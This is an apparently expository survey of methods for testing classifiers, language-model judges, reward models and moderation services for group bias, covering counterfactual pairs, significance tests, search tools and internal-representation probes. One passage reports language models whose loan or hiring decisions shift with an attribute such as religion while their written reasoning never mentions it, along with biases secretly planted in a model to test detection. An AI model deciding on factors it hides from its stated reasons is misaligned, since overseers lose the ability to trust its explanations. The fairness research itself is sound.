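People usually review the pairs and discard the bad ones, which can remove most of the data. In two datasets of edited face images, human filtering cut 720 pairs to 230 and 632 pairs to 144. Developers can also discard sentence pairs automatically when a language model gives one sentence a much lower probability than the other.

Reviewers can easily miss small changes in polish, however, and language models tend to tidy whatever they rewrite. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem on a reward model in *RATE*. In a set of film reviews, they added typos only to those that began with a vowel. A review's first letter should not affect its score. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each review so that those starting with a vowel started with a consonant, and vice versa, and told it to change nothing else. It corrected the typos anyway. One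 review scored −7.6 originally and −5.6 after the rewrite, so a direct comparison suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

Their solution was to rewrite the text a second time, back to a vowel. The result scored −5.6, the same as the first rewrite, and the apparent effect vanished. Both texts had now been through GPT-4o, so neither had typos. For a text y that has the attribute, let Re(y, 0) be the rewrite that removes it, let Re(…, 1) be a rewrite that puts it back, and let R be the score. The estimated effect is the average over many texts of

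R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

As the researchers added more typos to the reviews that began with a vowel, the estimate from a single rewrite moved further from zero, while the estimate from the double rewrite stayed close to zero, the correct value.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add to the score independently of the attribute. Both assumptions are riskier for social groups than for vowels, and the paper tests only attributes such as length, sentiment and helpfulness. The first would fail if a language model made a text gentler whenever its subject became a woman, because that change would appear in only one member of the pair and would not cancel. The second would fail if a filter penalized typos more heavily in comments that mention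 one group, and a test on tidied text would miss this.

The double rewrite does provide a simple check on the rewriter. If the rewriter changes only the attribute, texts rewritten twice should score the same as the originals. When Reber and colleagues changed the sentiment of chatbot responses and then changed it back, the scores shifted noticeably.

### Three ways to measure the difference

For pair i, let f(xᵢ) and f(xᵢ′) be the two scores. Let d(xᵢ) and d(xᵢ′) be the two decisions, with 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". A tester with n pairs whose members deserve equal outputs can calculate:

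Counterfactual gap = (1/n) Σᵢ |f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ′)|

Flip rate = (1/n) Σᵢ |d(xᵢ) − d(xᵢ′)|

Signed difference in acceptance = (1/n) Σᵢ [d(xᵢ) − d(xᵢ′)]

The counterfactual gap is the average absolute difference in score between the two versions in each pair. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the two versions receive different decisions, and it depends on the decision threshold. The signed difference shows which group receives higher scores on average. Asymmetric pairs need a separate calculation.

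All three are necessary, as a small invented example makes clear. A CV screener accepts candidates who score at least 0.5.

| Pair | Score as group A | Score as group B | Difference | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.48 | +0.14 | Only A accepted |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.10 | Only B accepted |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.78 | +0.02 | Both accepted |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.36 | −0.06 | Both rejected |

The average signed change in score and the signed difference in acceptance are both zero, so neither group does better overall. But the counterfactual gap is 0.08 and the flip rate is 50%, which means half of these candidates get a decision that depends on their group.

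Flip rates for real classifiers are usually much lower. Qian and colleagues measured them on five standard language tasks and called the metric "fairscore". The flip rates for RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, ranged from 2.2% to 7.6%.

The applicant-ranking test also showed small average changes and larger individual ones. Across the nine variants, average scores rose by between 0.0013 and 0.0074 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the average candidate moved by 4.3 to 5.3 places in a ranking of 100. For a shortlist of ten, the flip rate was between 1.6% and 3.2%. This rate is low because the denominator includes the many candidates who were never near the shortlist. In the worst variants, 8 of the 50 people on the five shortlists lost their places.

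Yashwant and colleagues ranked the CVs in each variant only against one another, which makes their test weaker than it looks. Every shortlist has ten places, so another candidate replaces each one who drops off, and the signed difference in acceptance is always zero. If the software deducted the same number of points from every older woman with a disability, the ranks in that variant would not change. A tester can catch such a penalty by changing one CV at a time and leaving the competing CVs unchanged.

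### Running the same input twice

A simple classifier usually gives the same output for the same input, but a language model may generate words partly at random, so its decision can change even when the prompt doesn't. If a language-model judge reverses 4% of its decisions when rerun on identical inputs, a 6% flip rate on counterfactual pairs is much weaker evidence of bias than it would otherwise be. The tester therefore has to run each input at least twice and report both rates.

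Rewriting adds its own noise, so another control is to send the original through the same rewriting process without changing the group. The applicant-ranking test had neither control. It used one language model to write the variants and another to summarise each CV before scoring, and the researchers ran the whole test once. Some of the movement of four or five places may come from those steps. The researchers acknowledge that repeated trials are necessary before anyone relies on the results.

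Romero-Arjona and colleagues measured repeatability by running 134 tests ten times on each of 11 language models. They calculated the entropy of the verdicts, which is 0 when all ten agree and 1 when they split five to five. Tests that added a group to an open question averaged 0.52, slightly less consistent than a nine-to-one split. Tests that asked for a score from 1 to 5 averaged 0.10, so short, fixed answers are preferable when the tester can choose the format. These figures don't measure how often the method would find "bias" between two answers to the same question.

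### Testing whether the difference is chance

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 pairs of CVs through a screener. The screener accepts only the group A version in 40 pairs, accepts only the group B version in 20, and makes the same decision on both versions in the other 940. The flip rate is 60/1,000, or 6%. The signed difference is (40 − 20)/1,000, or 2 percentage points in favour of group A.

McNemar's test is the standard way to check whether such an imbalance could be chance. It ignores the pairs that agree and treats the flips like coin tosses, which should split about evenly if neither group has an advantage. With b flips one way and c the other, the statistic is

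(b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 20)² / 60 = 6.67

If the screener favoured neither group, a value at least this large would occur about 1% of the time (p ≈ 0.01). Yashwant and colleagues use a slightly more conservative version of the test, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it and gives p ≈ 0.014 here. When there are fewer than 25 flips, they calculate the exact coin-toss probability instead.

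This result is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, but it is weaker evidence of bias if the tester tried 20 sensitive attributes. Even if the screener were unbiased on all of them and the tests were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one produced a p-value below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/20 = 0.0025, and the result is not significant at that threshold.

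Yashwant and colleagues chose the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings rather than trying to prevent every one. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 0.05 × k/20. The fourth threshold is 0.01, so the result above would pass if three other attributes had smaller p-values.

A non-significant result after the Bonferroni correction doesn't show that the screener is unbiased. With 1,400 pairs and the same proportions, there would be 56 flips one way and 28 the other, giving a statistic of 9.33 and a p-value of about 0.002, which is below the Bonferroni threshold. The pairs also have to be reasonably independent. A thousand sentences made from ten templates contain much less information than a thousand different comments.

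A very large test can have the opposite problem and detect differences too small to matter. In the applicant-ranking test, only one variant, the older woman with a disability, had an average score shift that remained statistically significant after correction, and the shift was just 0.0074 in her favour.

McNemar's test also detects only an imbalance in the direction of the flips. If the flips had split 30 to 30, the statistic would be zero even though 60 decisions changed. To learn whether the group affects individual decisions, the tester has to compare the flip rate with the flip rate for repeated identical inputs. The test is useless for the applicant-ranking study's shortlists, which always pass because equal numbers of candidates enter and leave them.

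### Comparing open-ended answers

Many of the systems that people now want to test write paragraphs, so there are no scores to subtract. One way to test them is metamorphic testing, a software engineering method for programs whose correct output nobody knows. For example, nobody can list every correct result of a search for "mystery" in a huge online bookshop, but sorting the results by price should not change which books appear. The tester specifies a relation like this, runs the program on an original input and a changed one, and checks whether the relation holds. A counterfactual pair is a metamorphic test in which the tester changes the group mentioned in the input.

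*METAL* (2023), a framework by Hyun and colleagues, applied this to language models. One of its tests asks a model the same question twice, first directly and then with an introduction such as "A gay person asks you the following question". The model counts as fair if the two answers are identical or one contains the other. This rule is far too strict for free text. When Romero-Arjona and colleagues applied it to their own tests, every pair failed.

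*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) describes CAFFE, a framework that structures each test like a conventional software test case. The tester records the purpose of the prompt, any earlier conversation, the model and its settings, and the level of similarity that counts as fair. CAFFE then adds the pair of prompts, the measured similarity and a pass or fail result. This improves record-keeping because another team can see exactly what each result means and repeat the test.

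CAFFE builds its prompts from 1,508 entries, each combining a stereotype with two groups, such as emotional sensitivity with gay men and straight men. A language model turns each entry into 12 prompt pairs for each type of request. CAFFE fails a pair if the similarity between the two answers is below 0.9.

On a sample of 10,858 pairs of prompts, GPT-4o mini failed 75% of the time, Mistral 7B 89% and Llama 2 93%. These figures are weak evidence of bias. Parziale and colleagues tried three ways of measuring similarity and chose the one that produced the most failures, which is based on which words occur together. With a measure based on BERT, a neural language model, GPT-4o mini's failure rate never exceeded 6.3%. The researchers report no comparison between two answers to the same prompt, so ordinary variation in wording may account for many of the failures. Some pairs also deserve different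 answers. In one pair, the prompts are about how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men and of straight men, and a well-informed answer would differ between the two.

The claim that CAFFE detects up to 60% more failures than *METAL* is hard to accept for the same reasons. On toxicity detection, Llama 2 failed about 32% of *METAL*'s tests and 94% of CAFFE's. Parziale and colleagues took the lower figure from the earlier paper without rerunning its tests, and nobody checked how many of the extra failures were genuine.

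Meta-Fair uses 14 relations and chooses the comparison based on the type of answer. Four of them use a simple rule. A pair fails if two yes-or-no answers or two multiple-choice answers differ, if two ratings on a five-point scale are at least three points apart, or if two ranked lists have a correlation below 0.3. For the other ten, a language-model judge decides whether the group influenced the answer.

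The researchers tested whether the judge detects bias better when it sees both answers. They measured precision, the share of flagged cases that people also considered biased, and recall, the share of biased cases that the judge flagged. Llama 3.3, the judge they eventually chose, had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.20 when it saw only the answer about the group. When it saw both answers, its recall rose to 0.67 but its precision fell to 0.76.

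In their main experiment, Romero-Arjona and colleagues ran 3,350 tests on each of 11 models and flagged 29% of the results as biased. Two people reviewed 670 of the flagged cases, and the reported precision was 92%. That figure appears to leave out 86 cases with a faulty question or an unusable answer. With those included, about 80% of the reviewed cases showed real bias. This is still much better evidence than CAFFE provides, because people checked the answers.

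The share of tests flagged varied with the relation, from 3% for ratings to 85% for sentence completion. This is partly because a three-point difference on a five-point scale is a strict requirement, while almost any two endings to "A child from a poor family would likely dream of becoming a" and the same sentence without "poor" will differ. The 29% therefore averages tests of very different strictness and does not estimate how often these models are biased. For the question that *METAL* introduces by naming the asker's group, the judge flagged only 7% of pairs, whereas exact matching had marked them all as failures.

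Testers can depend much less on thresholds if they first measure how much a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same. They can run each version of the prompt several times and compare the average similarity between answers to the same version with the average similarity between answers to different versions. GPT-4o mini's answers to CAFFE's paired questions had an average similarity of 0.80. If two answers to the same question would also score about 0.80, that figure is no evidence of bias, but if they would score 0.95, changing the group changed the answers considerably.

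## Searching for bias pathways nobody has listed

A counterfactual test starts from a list of things to change, such as names, group words or religions, and it can only find bias in what is on the list. If a hiring model favours applicants who speak Spanish, a tester who swaps only names will miss this. A test can also miss bias involving a listed attribute if it uses the wrong inputs. For example, a lender might treat two groups differently only when an applicant's savings fall within a narrow range, and a few hundred ordinary applications may include hardly anyone in that range. Some search methods look for inputs on which a known attribute affects the decision, and others look for attributes that aren't on the list.

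### Searching a table of features

The first search tools came from software engineering and tested programs that read a table of features, such as age, income and race. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) introduced Themis, which needs only a list of the features and their permitted values. It generates random applicants, pairs each with a counterfactual that differs only in the sensitive attribute, and estimates the flip rate over all possible inputs. This catches a program that approves two groups at the same rate but chooses carefully from one and at random from the other, which a comparison of approval rates would miss.

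Testing combinations of attributes could take far too long, so Themis uses a shortcut. Two applicants who differ only in race also count as a pair when Themis tests race and age together, so adding an attribute to the set can't lower the score. If the score for race alone exceeds the tester's limit, the score for every larger combination that includes race does too, and Themis can skip them all. Galhotra and colleagues report that shortcuts of this kind make the set of tests 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

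Themis was tested on 20 systems, 12 of which came from earlier work on avoiding discrimination. Some of the supposedly fair techniques discriminated on as much as 98% of part of the input space. That figure counts every possible applicant equally, including many unlike any real applicant, so it may overstate how many real people are affected. Themis can also miss a lot of discrimination because it changes only the sensitive attribute. In 2016, Amazon's software left minority neighbourhoods out of free same-day delivery without using race explicitly, so changing a race column would not have revealed the problem.

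Random generation is also inefficient when discrimination is rare. The survey *Fairness Testing* (2022) describes a later tool, Aequitas, that searches in two phases. The first tries random inputs until it finds some for which changing a protected attribute, such as race, changes the decision. The second makes small changes to the other features of those inputs, on the theory that inputs close to a discriminatory one are probably discriminatory too. If the decision for a 40-year-old with £3,000 in savings depends on race, Aequitas might next try a 41-year-old with £3,100.

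Neural networks allow a more directed search. The gradient of a network's output measures how fast the output changes as each input feature increases. A search can follow the gradient towards inputs where changing the attribute is most likely to change the decision. *How fair are we?* (2024), a review of fairness tools, lists two that work this way, the Adversarial Discrimination Finder and its successor EIDIG. These methods find discriminatory inputs faster than random search, but because they focus on areas where such inputs are common, the number they find is a poor measure of how often the program discriminates. A random or representative sample gives a better estimate of that rate.

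### Rules for where a program discriminates

A list of thousands of discriminatory inputs is hard to use. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Invariants*, turn such a list into rules that describe where the discrimination happens. Their tool, Remi, has four steps:

1. Build counterfactual pairs and run the program on both members.
2. Label each pair "fair" if the decisions agree and "unfair" if they differ.
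3. Train a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the features, to predict that label.
4. Turn each branch that leads mostly to unfair pairs into a rule.

The tree therefore learns where the program's decisions depend on the group. It does not try to learn whom the program accepts.

One of their test programs screens job applicants using years of experience and college rank, where a lower rank is better. It hires anyone whose college rank is 5 or lower, or whose years of experience minus college rank is above −5. The decision never uses ethnicity, but the simulation adds 5 to the college rank of everyone in one ethnic group. An applicant outside that group with 13 years of experience and a college rank of 16 scores −3 and is hired. The same applicant in that group would have a rank of 21, score −8 and be rejected.

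Remi generated 30,000 applicants and found 2,250 whose outcome flipped. Its most productive rule covered 301 of them. These applicants had a college rank between 14.6 and 17.25 and between 12 and 14.8 years' experience, and their rank would rise if they were in the other group. The rule correctly shows that ethnicity affects the decision through college rank, but only because the researchers had already specified that ethnicity changes college rank. With real data, someone has to supply that causal knowledge, which is usually the hard part.

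The rules are also harder to read than they need to be. For nearly all of these applicants, the outcome flips when experience minus the better of the two ranks is above −5 and no higher than 0. Remi needed 97 rules to cover 98% of the cases, because each question in its tree concerns only one feature, so the tree has to approximate a diagonal band with many small rectangles. Remi does better when the logic is simple. For a program that predicts reoffending, it found that sex mattered only for defendants aged 20 or under with at most three prior offences, and this one rule covered all 206 cases.

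Akash and colleagues then used the rules as guardrails. When an applicant matches a rule, the program withholds its decision and passes the case to a person. On the hiring program, this cut the discriminatory cases from 2,250 to 2, but it also sent to review 2,670 applicants whose outcomes did not depend on ethnicity. In four of the other five programs, discriminatory cases fell to zero with few false alarms. The fifth, which includes a random element, still had 1,338 of its original 3,286 discriminatory cases.

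They also tested Remi on neural networks, using pairs found by three search tools: Themis, ExpGA, which breeds new test cases from earlier ones, and LIMI, which tries to generate realistic people. These are the results for one network that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000:

| Search tool | Discriminatory cases found | Left after guardrails | Found after retraining on the cases instead |
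|---|---|---|---|
| Themis | 7,173 | 4,111 | 7,571 |
| ExpGA | 26,647 | 4,234 | 15,687 |
| LIMI | 38,049 | 4,294 | 13,338 |

The guardrails removed 43% of the cases found by Themis and almost 90% of those found by LIMI, but about 4,200 cases remained with either tool. The percentages differ mainly because the tools found very different numbers of cases in the same network, so a claim such as "80% less discrimination" depends heavily on which tool was used. The comparison with retraining also favours the guardrails, because they withhold decisions on some cases while a retrained network still decides every one. Whether this makes the outcome fairer depends on the people who review the withheld cases.

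### Asking a language model what to test

All of these tools need someone to name the sensitive attribute, and most need data in a table, so they can't be used on a CV or loan application written in prose. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model both proposes the attributes and writes the test pairs. The pipeline needs only a set of inputs and query access to the model under test.

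The pipeline first converts each input into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups similar inputs into ten clusters. It takes three inputs from each cluster and asks a language model which features of these 30 texts might affect a decision. Clustering makes it more likely that the 30 cover different kinds of applicant. The language model doesn't see any of the decisions, so chance patterns in them can't influence its suggestions.

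For each proposed attribute, the language model writes instructions for adding it to an input and removing it. Following these instructions gives two versions of every application, one that emphasises the attribute and one that downplays or omits it. A second language model checks whether the two versions differ in anything else. This check removed 42% of the proposed attributes.

The pipeline then runs the model under test on 20 inputs from each cluster and doubles that number at each stage. It applies McNemar's test to the flips, with the Bonferroni correction for the number of attributes. Looking at the results after every stage gives chance more opportunities to produce a significant one, so the threshold starts out extremely strict and relaxes as the data accumulate. When a fraction t of the inputs has been used, the threshold is

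α(t) = 2 × [1 − Φ(z/√t)]

Here Φ(v) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below v, and we choose z so that the last threshold equals the Bonferroni threshold. With 20 attributes, the last threshold is 0.0025 and z is 3.02. To count as significant, an attribute needs a p-value below about 0.0000000015 after a quarter of the inputs and below about 0.00002 after half, so only very strong effects can end a test early.

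Once there have been at least 25 flips, the pipeline also simulates the rest of the test and drops the attribute if its chance of reaching significance is below 1%. Together, the two stopping rules saved about a third of the computation.

The last part of the pipeline examines the reasoning that the model writes before it decides. Arcuschin and colleagues look for "unverbalized" biases, which affect the decision but don't appear among the model's stated reasons. They therefore drop an attribute if the model cites it in more than 30% of its ordinary responses, or in more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. Calling the attribute "not a factor" counts as citing it, but just repeating a detail from the application doesn't.

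They tested seven models: Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. The models decided whether to interview job applicants (1,336 inputs), approve loans (2,500) and admit university applicants (1,500). The table gives the rise in acceptance rate, in percentage points, for each attribute that passed all the filters.

| Task | Attribute favoured | Models affected | Effect |
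|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Female | 5 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Black-sounding name or other sign of being Black | 5 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Ability to speak Spanish | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Female | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Loans | Minority race or ethnicity | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loans | Proficiency in English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Loans | Formal writing | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
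| Admissions | Female | 3 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| Admissions | Minority race or ethnicity | 4 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

Every gender effect favoured women, and every race effect favoured the minority group. Earlier researchers, who chose which attributes to test, had found the gender and race effects on the same CVs. The effects of Spanish, English proficiency and formal writing were new, and a tester with the usual list of protected groups would probably have missed them. The job description did not ask for Spanish. A follow-up test suggested that QwQ-32B was responding partly to the applicant's apparent ethnicity or culture, not just to the extra language.

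Claude Sonnet 4 showed the religion effect. In one pair, the two applications had the same finances and differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation. The model rejected one, citing a debt-to-income ratio that was too high, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Across the flipped pairs for this attribute, the model cited religion only 12.4% of the time, so reading its reasoning would rarely have revealed the effect.

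These effects are biases only in a statistical sense. Arcuschin and colleagues say that a detected attribute is a candidate for further checking and "not a finding of discrimination". A lender might have a reason to care how well an applicant communicates, for example, although formal writing seems a poor guide to whether someone will repay a loan. A team may want to decide what counts as bias before it sees any results, but it can't write a rule for an attribute it hasn't thought of. The pipeline produces its full list of attributes before the statistical tests begin, so the team can write a rule for each one then.

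Arcuschin and colleagues also tested the pipeline on biases they had planted. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise certain attributes, sometimes secretly and sometimes openly. The pipeline caught 34 of the 40 secret biases, identified the direction of each correctly, and correctly filtered out all 40 open ones. In five runs of the loan test on Gemma 3 12B, the pipeline found a gender effect every time and an English-proficiency effect four times, and no run contradicted another.

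The direction of a reported effect may partly reflect other differences between the two versions, because the automatic quality check agreed only roughly with human judgments. About a third of the reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, which is odd for results that passed a much stricter test, and the smaller effects are worth retesting. The pipeline also finds only what its language model proposes.

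McNemar's test does not detect flips that balance out, so a model that favours women for some jobs and men for others could also pass. The hiring task could not reveal this pattern because its only job description was for a software engineer.

The filter for stated reasons can also hide bias from anyone who reads only the final list. Grok 4.1 Fast had no unverbalized biases in university admissions, mostly because it discussed applicants' demographics so freely that the filter removed 87% of the attributes. It sometimes counted an applicant's background as an advantage because it "adds diversity value". The filter is useful for finding what a person reading the model's reasoning would miss, but a bias stated openly is still a bias, so a fairness test should also report the effects the filter removes.

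### Measuring sensitivity inside the classifier

Input tests show that changing an attribute changes the output, but not how. People with access to a model's internal calculations can directly examine how the attribute affects the output, sometimes without writing any counterfactual pairs.

Prediction sensitivity, which Maughan, Ngong and Near (2022) proposed in a paper of that name, combines two gradients. They train a second network, A, to predict a person's group from the same features that the classifier F uses. For an input x, they calculate how strongly each feature affects each network, ignoring the sign, and multiply the results feature by feature:

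PS(x) = Σⱼ |∂A/∂xⱼ| × |∂F/∂xⱼ|

The sensitivity is high when the features that reveal someone's group also affect the decision. Suppose a lender's classifier uses income, postcode and length of employment, with gradients of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and the group network's gradients for the same features are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3. The sensitivity is 0.09 + 0.40 + 0.06 = 0.55. Most of it comes from postcode, so postcode is a likely bias pathway that nobody listed. The tester can then confirm this with pairs that differ only in postcode.

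The method needs data on people's group membership only for training, so an operator can calculate the score for every new applicant and send unusual cases to a human reviewer. Outside auditors usually can't use it because they don't have access to the classifier's gradients.

Real datasets do not record which predictions are unfair, so Maughan and colleagues trained a second classifier on counterfactually augmented data and treated a prediction as suspect when the two classifiers disagreed. On an income dataset, a suspect prediction had a higher sensitivity than a non-suspect one about 70% of the time for sex and 67% for race, compared with 50% by chance. On a reoffending dataset, the figures were about 77% and 75%.

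This evidence is weaker than it looks. Classifiers disagree most often about borderline cases, and the sigmoid is steepest at a probability of 0.5, so gradients tend to be large for those cases with or without bias. The method may therefore succeed partly by detecting borderline cases. Comparing it with a baseline that uses only each prediction's distance from the threshold would settle the question.

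Gradients can also miss bias, because they describe very small changes, while changing someone's race in the data is a large one. A very confident classifier may have a gradient close to zero and still give a different answer when the attribute changes completely. Maughan and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the gradient being smooth. They also expect some false alarms, because the group network learns every correlation with the group, including those that group membership doesn't cause.

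### Changing the group in the model's internal representation

Text models convert a passage into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and then classify the representation. In *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024) change the group in the representation instead of the text, so they can test passages that nobody could sensibly rewrite.

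They divide the representation x into two parts. One part, x∥, contains the information that a linear model could use to predict the group, and the other, x⊥, contains everything else. To change the group to z, they keep x⊥ and replace x∥ with the value that would be typical for a text about group z with the same x⊥:

new x∥ = W(z) x⊥ + b(z)

W(z) and b(z) come from ordinary regression on texts about group z, so the method takes very little compute. The classifier then scores the old and new representations as it would score the two members of a counterfactual pair.

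Lemberger and Saillenfest tried this on 399,423 short biographies with a classifier that predicts each person's occupation. When they changed the gender in the representation to female, the classifier corrected its label for some men's biographies to "interior designer". It had originally labelled 38% of these biographies "architect". The method recovered eight of the ten pairs of confused occupations that an earlier study had found by swapping gender words in the text.

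The researchers also compared edited representations with real text edits, using artificial sentences about people's moods. When mood was unrelated to gender in the training data, the classifier gave the edited text and the edited representation the same label 83% of the time. When they made sentences about women disproportionately joyful, agreement fell to 72%. The substitute was therefore less reliable when the classifier had learned a bias, which is when testers most need it.

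The size of the effect also differed. With balanced training data, real edits of gender shifted the predicted probabilities by 0.159 on average, while edits of the representation shifted them by only 0.013. With unbalanced data, the figures were 0.225 and 0.280. Lemberger and Saillenfest expected an estimate near zero for the balanced classifier because it had no link between gender and mood to learn. On that view, the 0.159 is mostly noise from swapping first names. But a classifier that reacts this much to a change of name may still treat people unequally, and a test on representations alone would miss that.

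The part of a biography's representation that predicts gender also contains whatever else correlates with gender in the data, which may include real information about the person's work. Changing that part can therefore change the apparent occupation too. The method can show that something associated with the group affects the output, but not whether it is the group word or a correlated topic.

### Tracing the route through a model

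Causal mediation analysis tries to find which parts of a model carry an effect. It applies the earlier division between direct and mediated effects to the model's components, such as a layer or a single unit in a neural network. The researcher runs the model on both inputs in a counterfactual pair and records the internal values. They then rerun it on the original input, replacing one component's value with the one recorded from the changed input.

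Suppose a comment gets a toxicity logit of −1.0, and the version that refers to another group gets 0.4. If replacing one component's value in the original run with its value from the second run raises the logit to −0.2, that component can account for 0.8 of the total difference of 1.4. The researcher can also change the input and hold the component at its original value. If the logit still rises by 0.6, that part of the effect reaches the output by a path outside the component.

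This gives stronger evidence than finding a component whose value differs between the two runs, because many differences have no effect on the output. The results can still be misleading. Components interact, so their separate contributions may not add up to the total, and each of two components may be able to produce the whole effect alone. An inserted value can also put the model in a state that no real input would produce. Someone still has to work out whether a component responds to a name, a dialect or something else before a developer can treat it as a bias pathway.

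Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, used a related method on language-model judges that score answers from 1 to 10. They took answers to 4,500 questions and added cues that should not affect the score. For example, they labelled an answer as the work of GPT-2, added that 87% of reviewers had found it unhelpful, or said that its author belonged to a certain social group. Unfavourable cues lowered the average score given by each of the seven judges, by between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). Favourable cues had much less effect.

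The researchers then looked at three smaller judges whose internal values they could read. For each pair in which the cue had clearly changed the score, they subtracted the judge's internal values for the plain answer from those for the answer with the cue. These differences pointed in similar directions for each type of cue. Let h be the internal values at one layer and v the typical direction. The researchers replaced h with

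h′ = h + αv

and let the judge finish its calculation. With a positive α, a plain answer received a score like that of an answer with the unfavourable cue. With a negative α, an answer with the cue got back close to its original score. Random directions of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect, so the result was not due to disturbing the judge in general. Using the direction for a different cue had less than half the effect of the right one but still several times that of a random one, which suggests that the biases partly overlap inside the judge.

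A simple linear model also used the directions to predict unfair scores, those that a cue would lower by at least one point. Given one answer that lost points and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly 82% of the time on three benchmarks not used to train it. A language model that read only the text was correct 63% of the time. An operator could use the linear model to flag doubtful scores without generating a counterfactual for each answer.

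Changing a score by pushing along a direction does not prove that the judge normally uses that direction. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using causal mediation to find out. Their results also provide little evidence about race or sex, because only one of the seven types of cue concerned the author's social identity, and one of its unfavourable versions described the author as "an extremist".

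The method also does not find unlisted biases by itself. The researchers chose the seven cues in advance and calculated the directions from them, and the three new benchmarks contained new questions with the same kinds of cue. Someone still has to propose a cue before anyone can look for its direction, and a search like that of Arcuschin and colleagues is one way to find cues to propose.

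## Testing the classifiers that check other systems

People use the outputs of safety filters, language-model judges and reward models to measure other systems. If one of these classifiers makes more mistakes on one group's texts, anyone who relies on its scores may find a false difference between groups or miss a real one.

### How a biased checker invents a disparity

Suppose a company uses a toxicity filter to compare a chatbot's answers to two groups of users, A and B. It collects 1,000 answers for each group, and 10% of each set are harmful. The filter catches 80% of the harmful answers in both sets, but it wrongly flags 2% of the harmless answers to group A and 8% of those to group B.

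| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful answers flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 18 | 72 |
| Reported rate of harm | 9.8% | 15.2% |

The company would conclude that the chatbot gives group B about 55% more harmful answers, even though the filter causes the whole difference. A larger sample would only make the company more confident in the wrong figure.

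If π is the true share of harmful answers, TPR the filter's true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate, then

reported rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

When π and TPR are the same for both groups, the reported gap is (1 − π) times the gap in false positive rates, which here is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 percentage points. The problem gets worse as harm gets rarer. If only 1% of the answers were harmful, the filter would flag 2.8% of answers for group A and 8.7% for group B, so the chatbot would look about three times as harmful for group B as for group A.

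The same filter can also hide a real difference. If 17% of the answers to group A and 10% of the answers to group B were harmful, the filter would report about 15% for both.

### Commercial moderation services

In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) tested four services that companies use to screen text: OpenAI's Moderation API, Perspective API, Google Cloud's text moderation and Clarifai. Most of their data came from Jigsaw's labelled comments, and they kept only comments that mentioned a single identity. For each attribute, they compared the share of comments flagged among those mentioning a majority group, such as heterosexual people, with the share flagged among those mentioning all the other groups combined.

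All four services had their largest gaps on sexual orientation. OpenAI's gap there was 13.2 percentage points, compared with 7.4 for gender, 5.1 for ethnicity and 3.3 for disability. Google's gaps were the smallest overall.

These figures are hard to interpret because they measure demographic parity, so even a perfect filter would show a gap if people write more abuse about gay people than about straight people. Achara and Chhabra tried to allow for this by repeating the comparison on comments that another classifier had rated as negative towards the group, but that classifier could also be biased. The Jigsaw comments have human toxicity labels, so comparing false positive rates would have been possible and much more informative.

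Google's good result may partly reflect how many comments its service flagged. At the researchers' threshold of 0.5, it flagged a far larger share than the other services did, and a filter that flags everything has a gap of zero. When the researchers raised the threshold to 0.7, Google's gaps grew and Perspective's shrank.

The researchers did not test counterfactual pairs, but another of their experiments is relevant to such tests. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite the comments without asking it to change any group. This changed the share of comments that OpenAI's service flagged by 20 to 32 percentage points, mostly because the service labeled "unsafe" comments "safe" after the rewrite. When the researchers read 200 of the rewritten harmful comments from the Jigsaw data, they judged only 19 to have become harmless. Because rewording alone changed OpenAI's results by more than any of the group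 gaps above, both members of a counterfactual pair should go through the same rewriter.

These numbers are for text-moderation-007, which OpenAI has since replaced. Its successor may have the same gaps, different ones, or none.

### Dialect

Researchers have known since at least 2019 that toxicity filters misjudge dialect. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that several widely used datasets linked features of African American English to higher toxicity ratings. Classifiers trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in that dialect.

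The human labels contributed to the bias. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was in. Labeling errors like these affect validation as well as training, because people who misread a dialect will approve of a filter that makes the same mistake.

The problem may extend to reward models. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test set in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer. They used rules to translate the prompts and answers into African American Language (the paper's term) and ran both versions through 17 reward models. Every model picked the better answer less often in the translated version, by four percentage points on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

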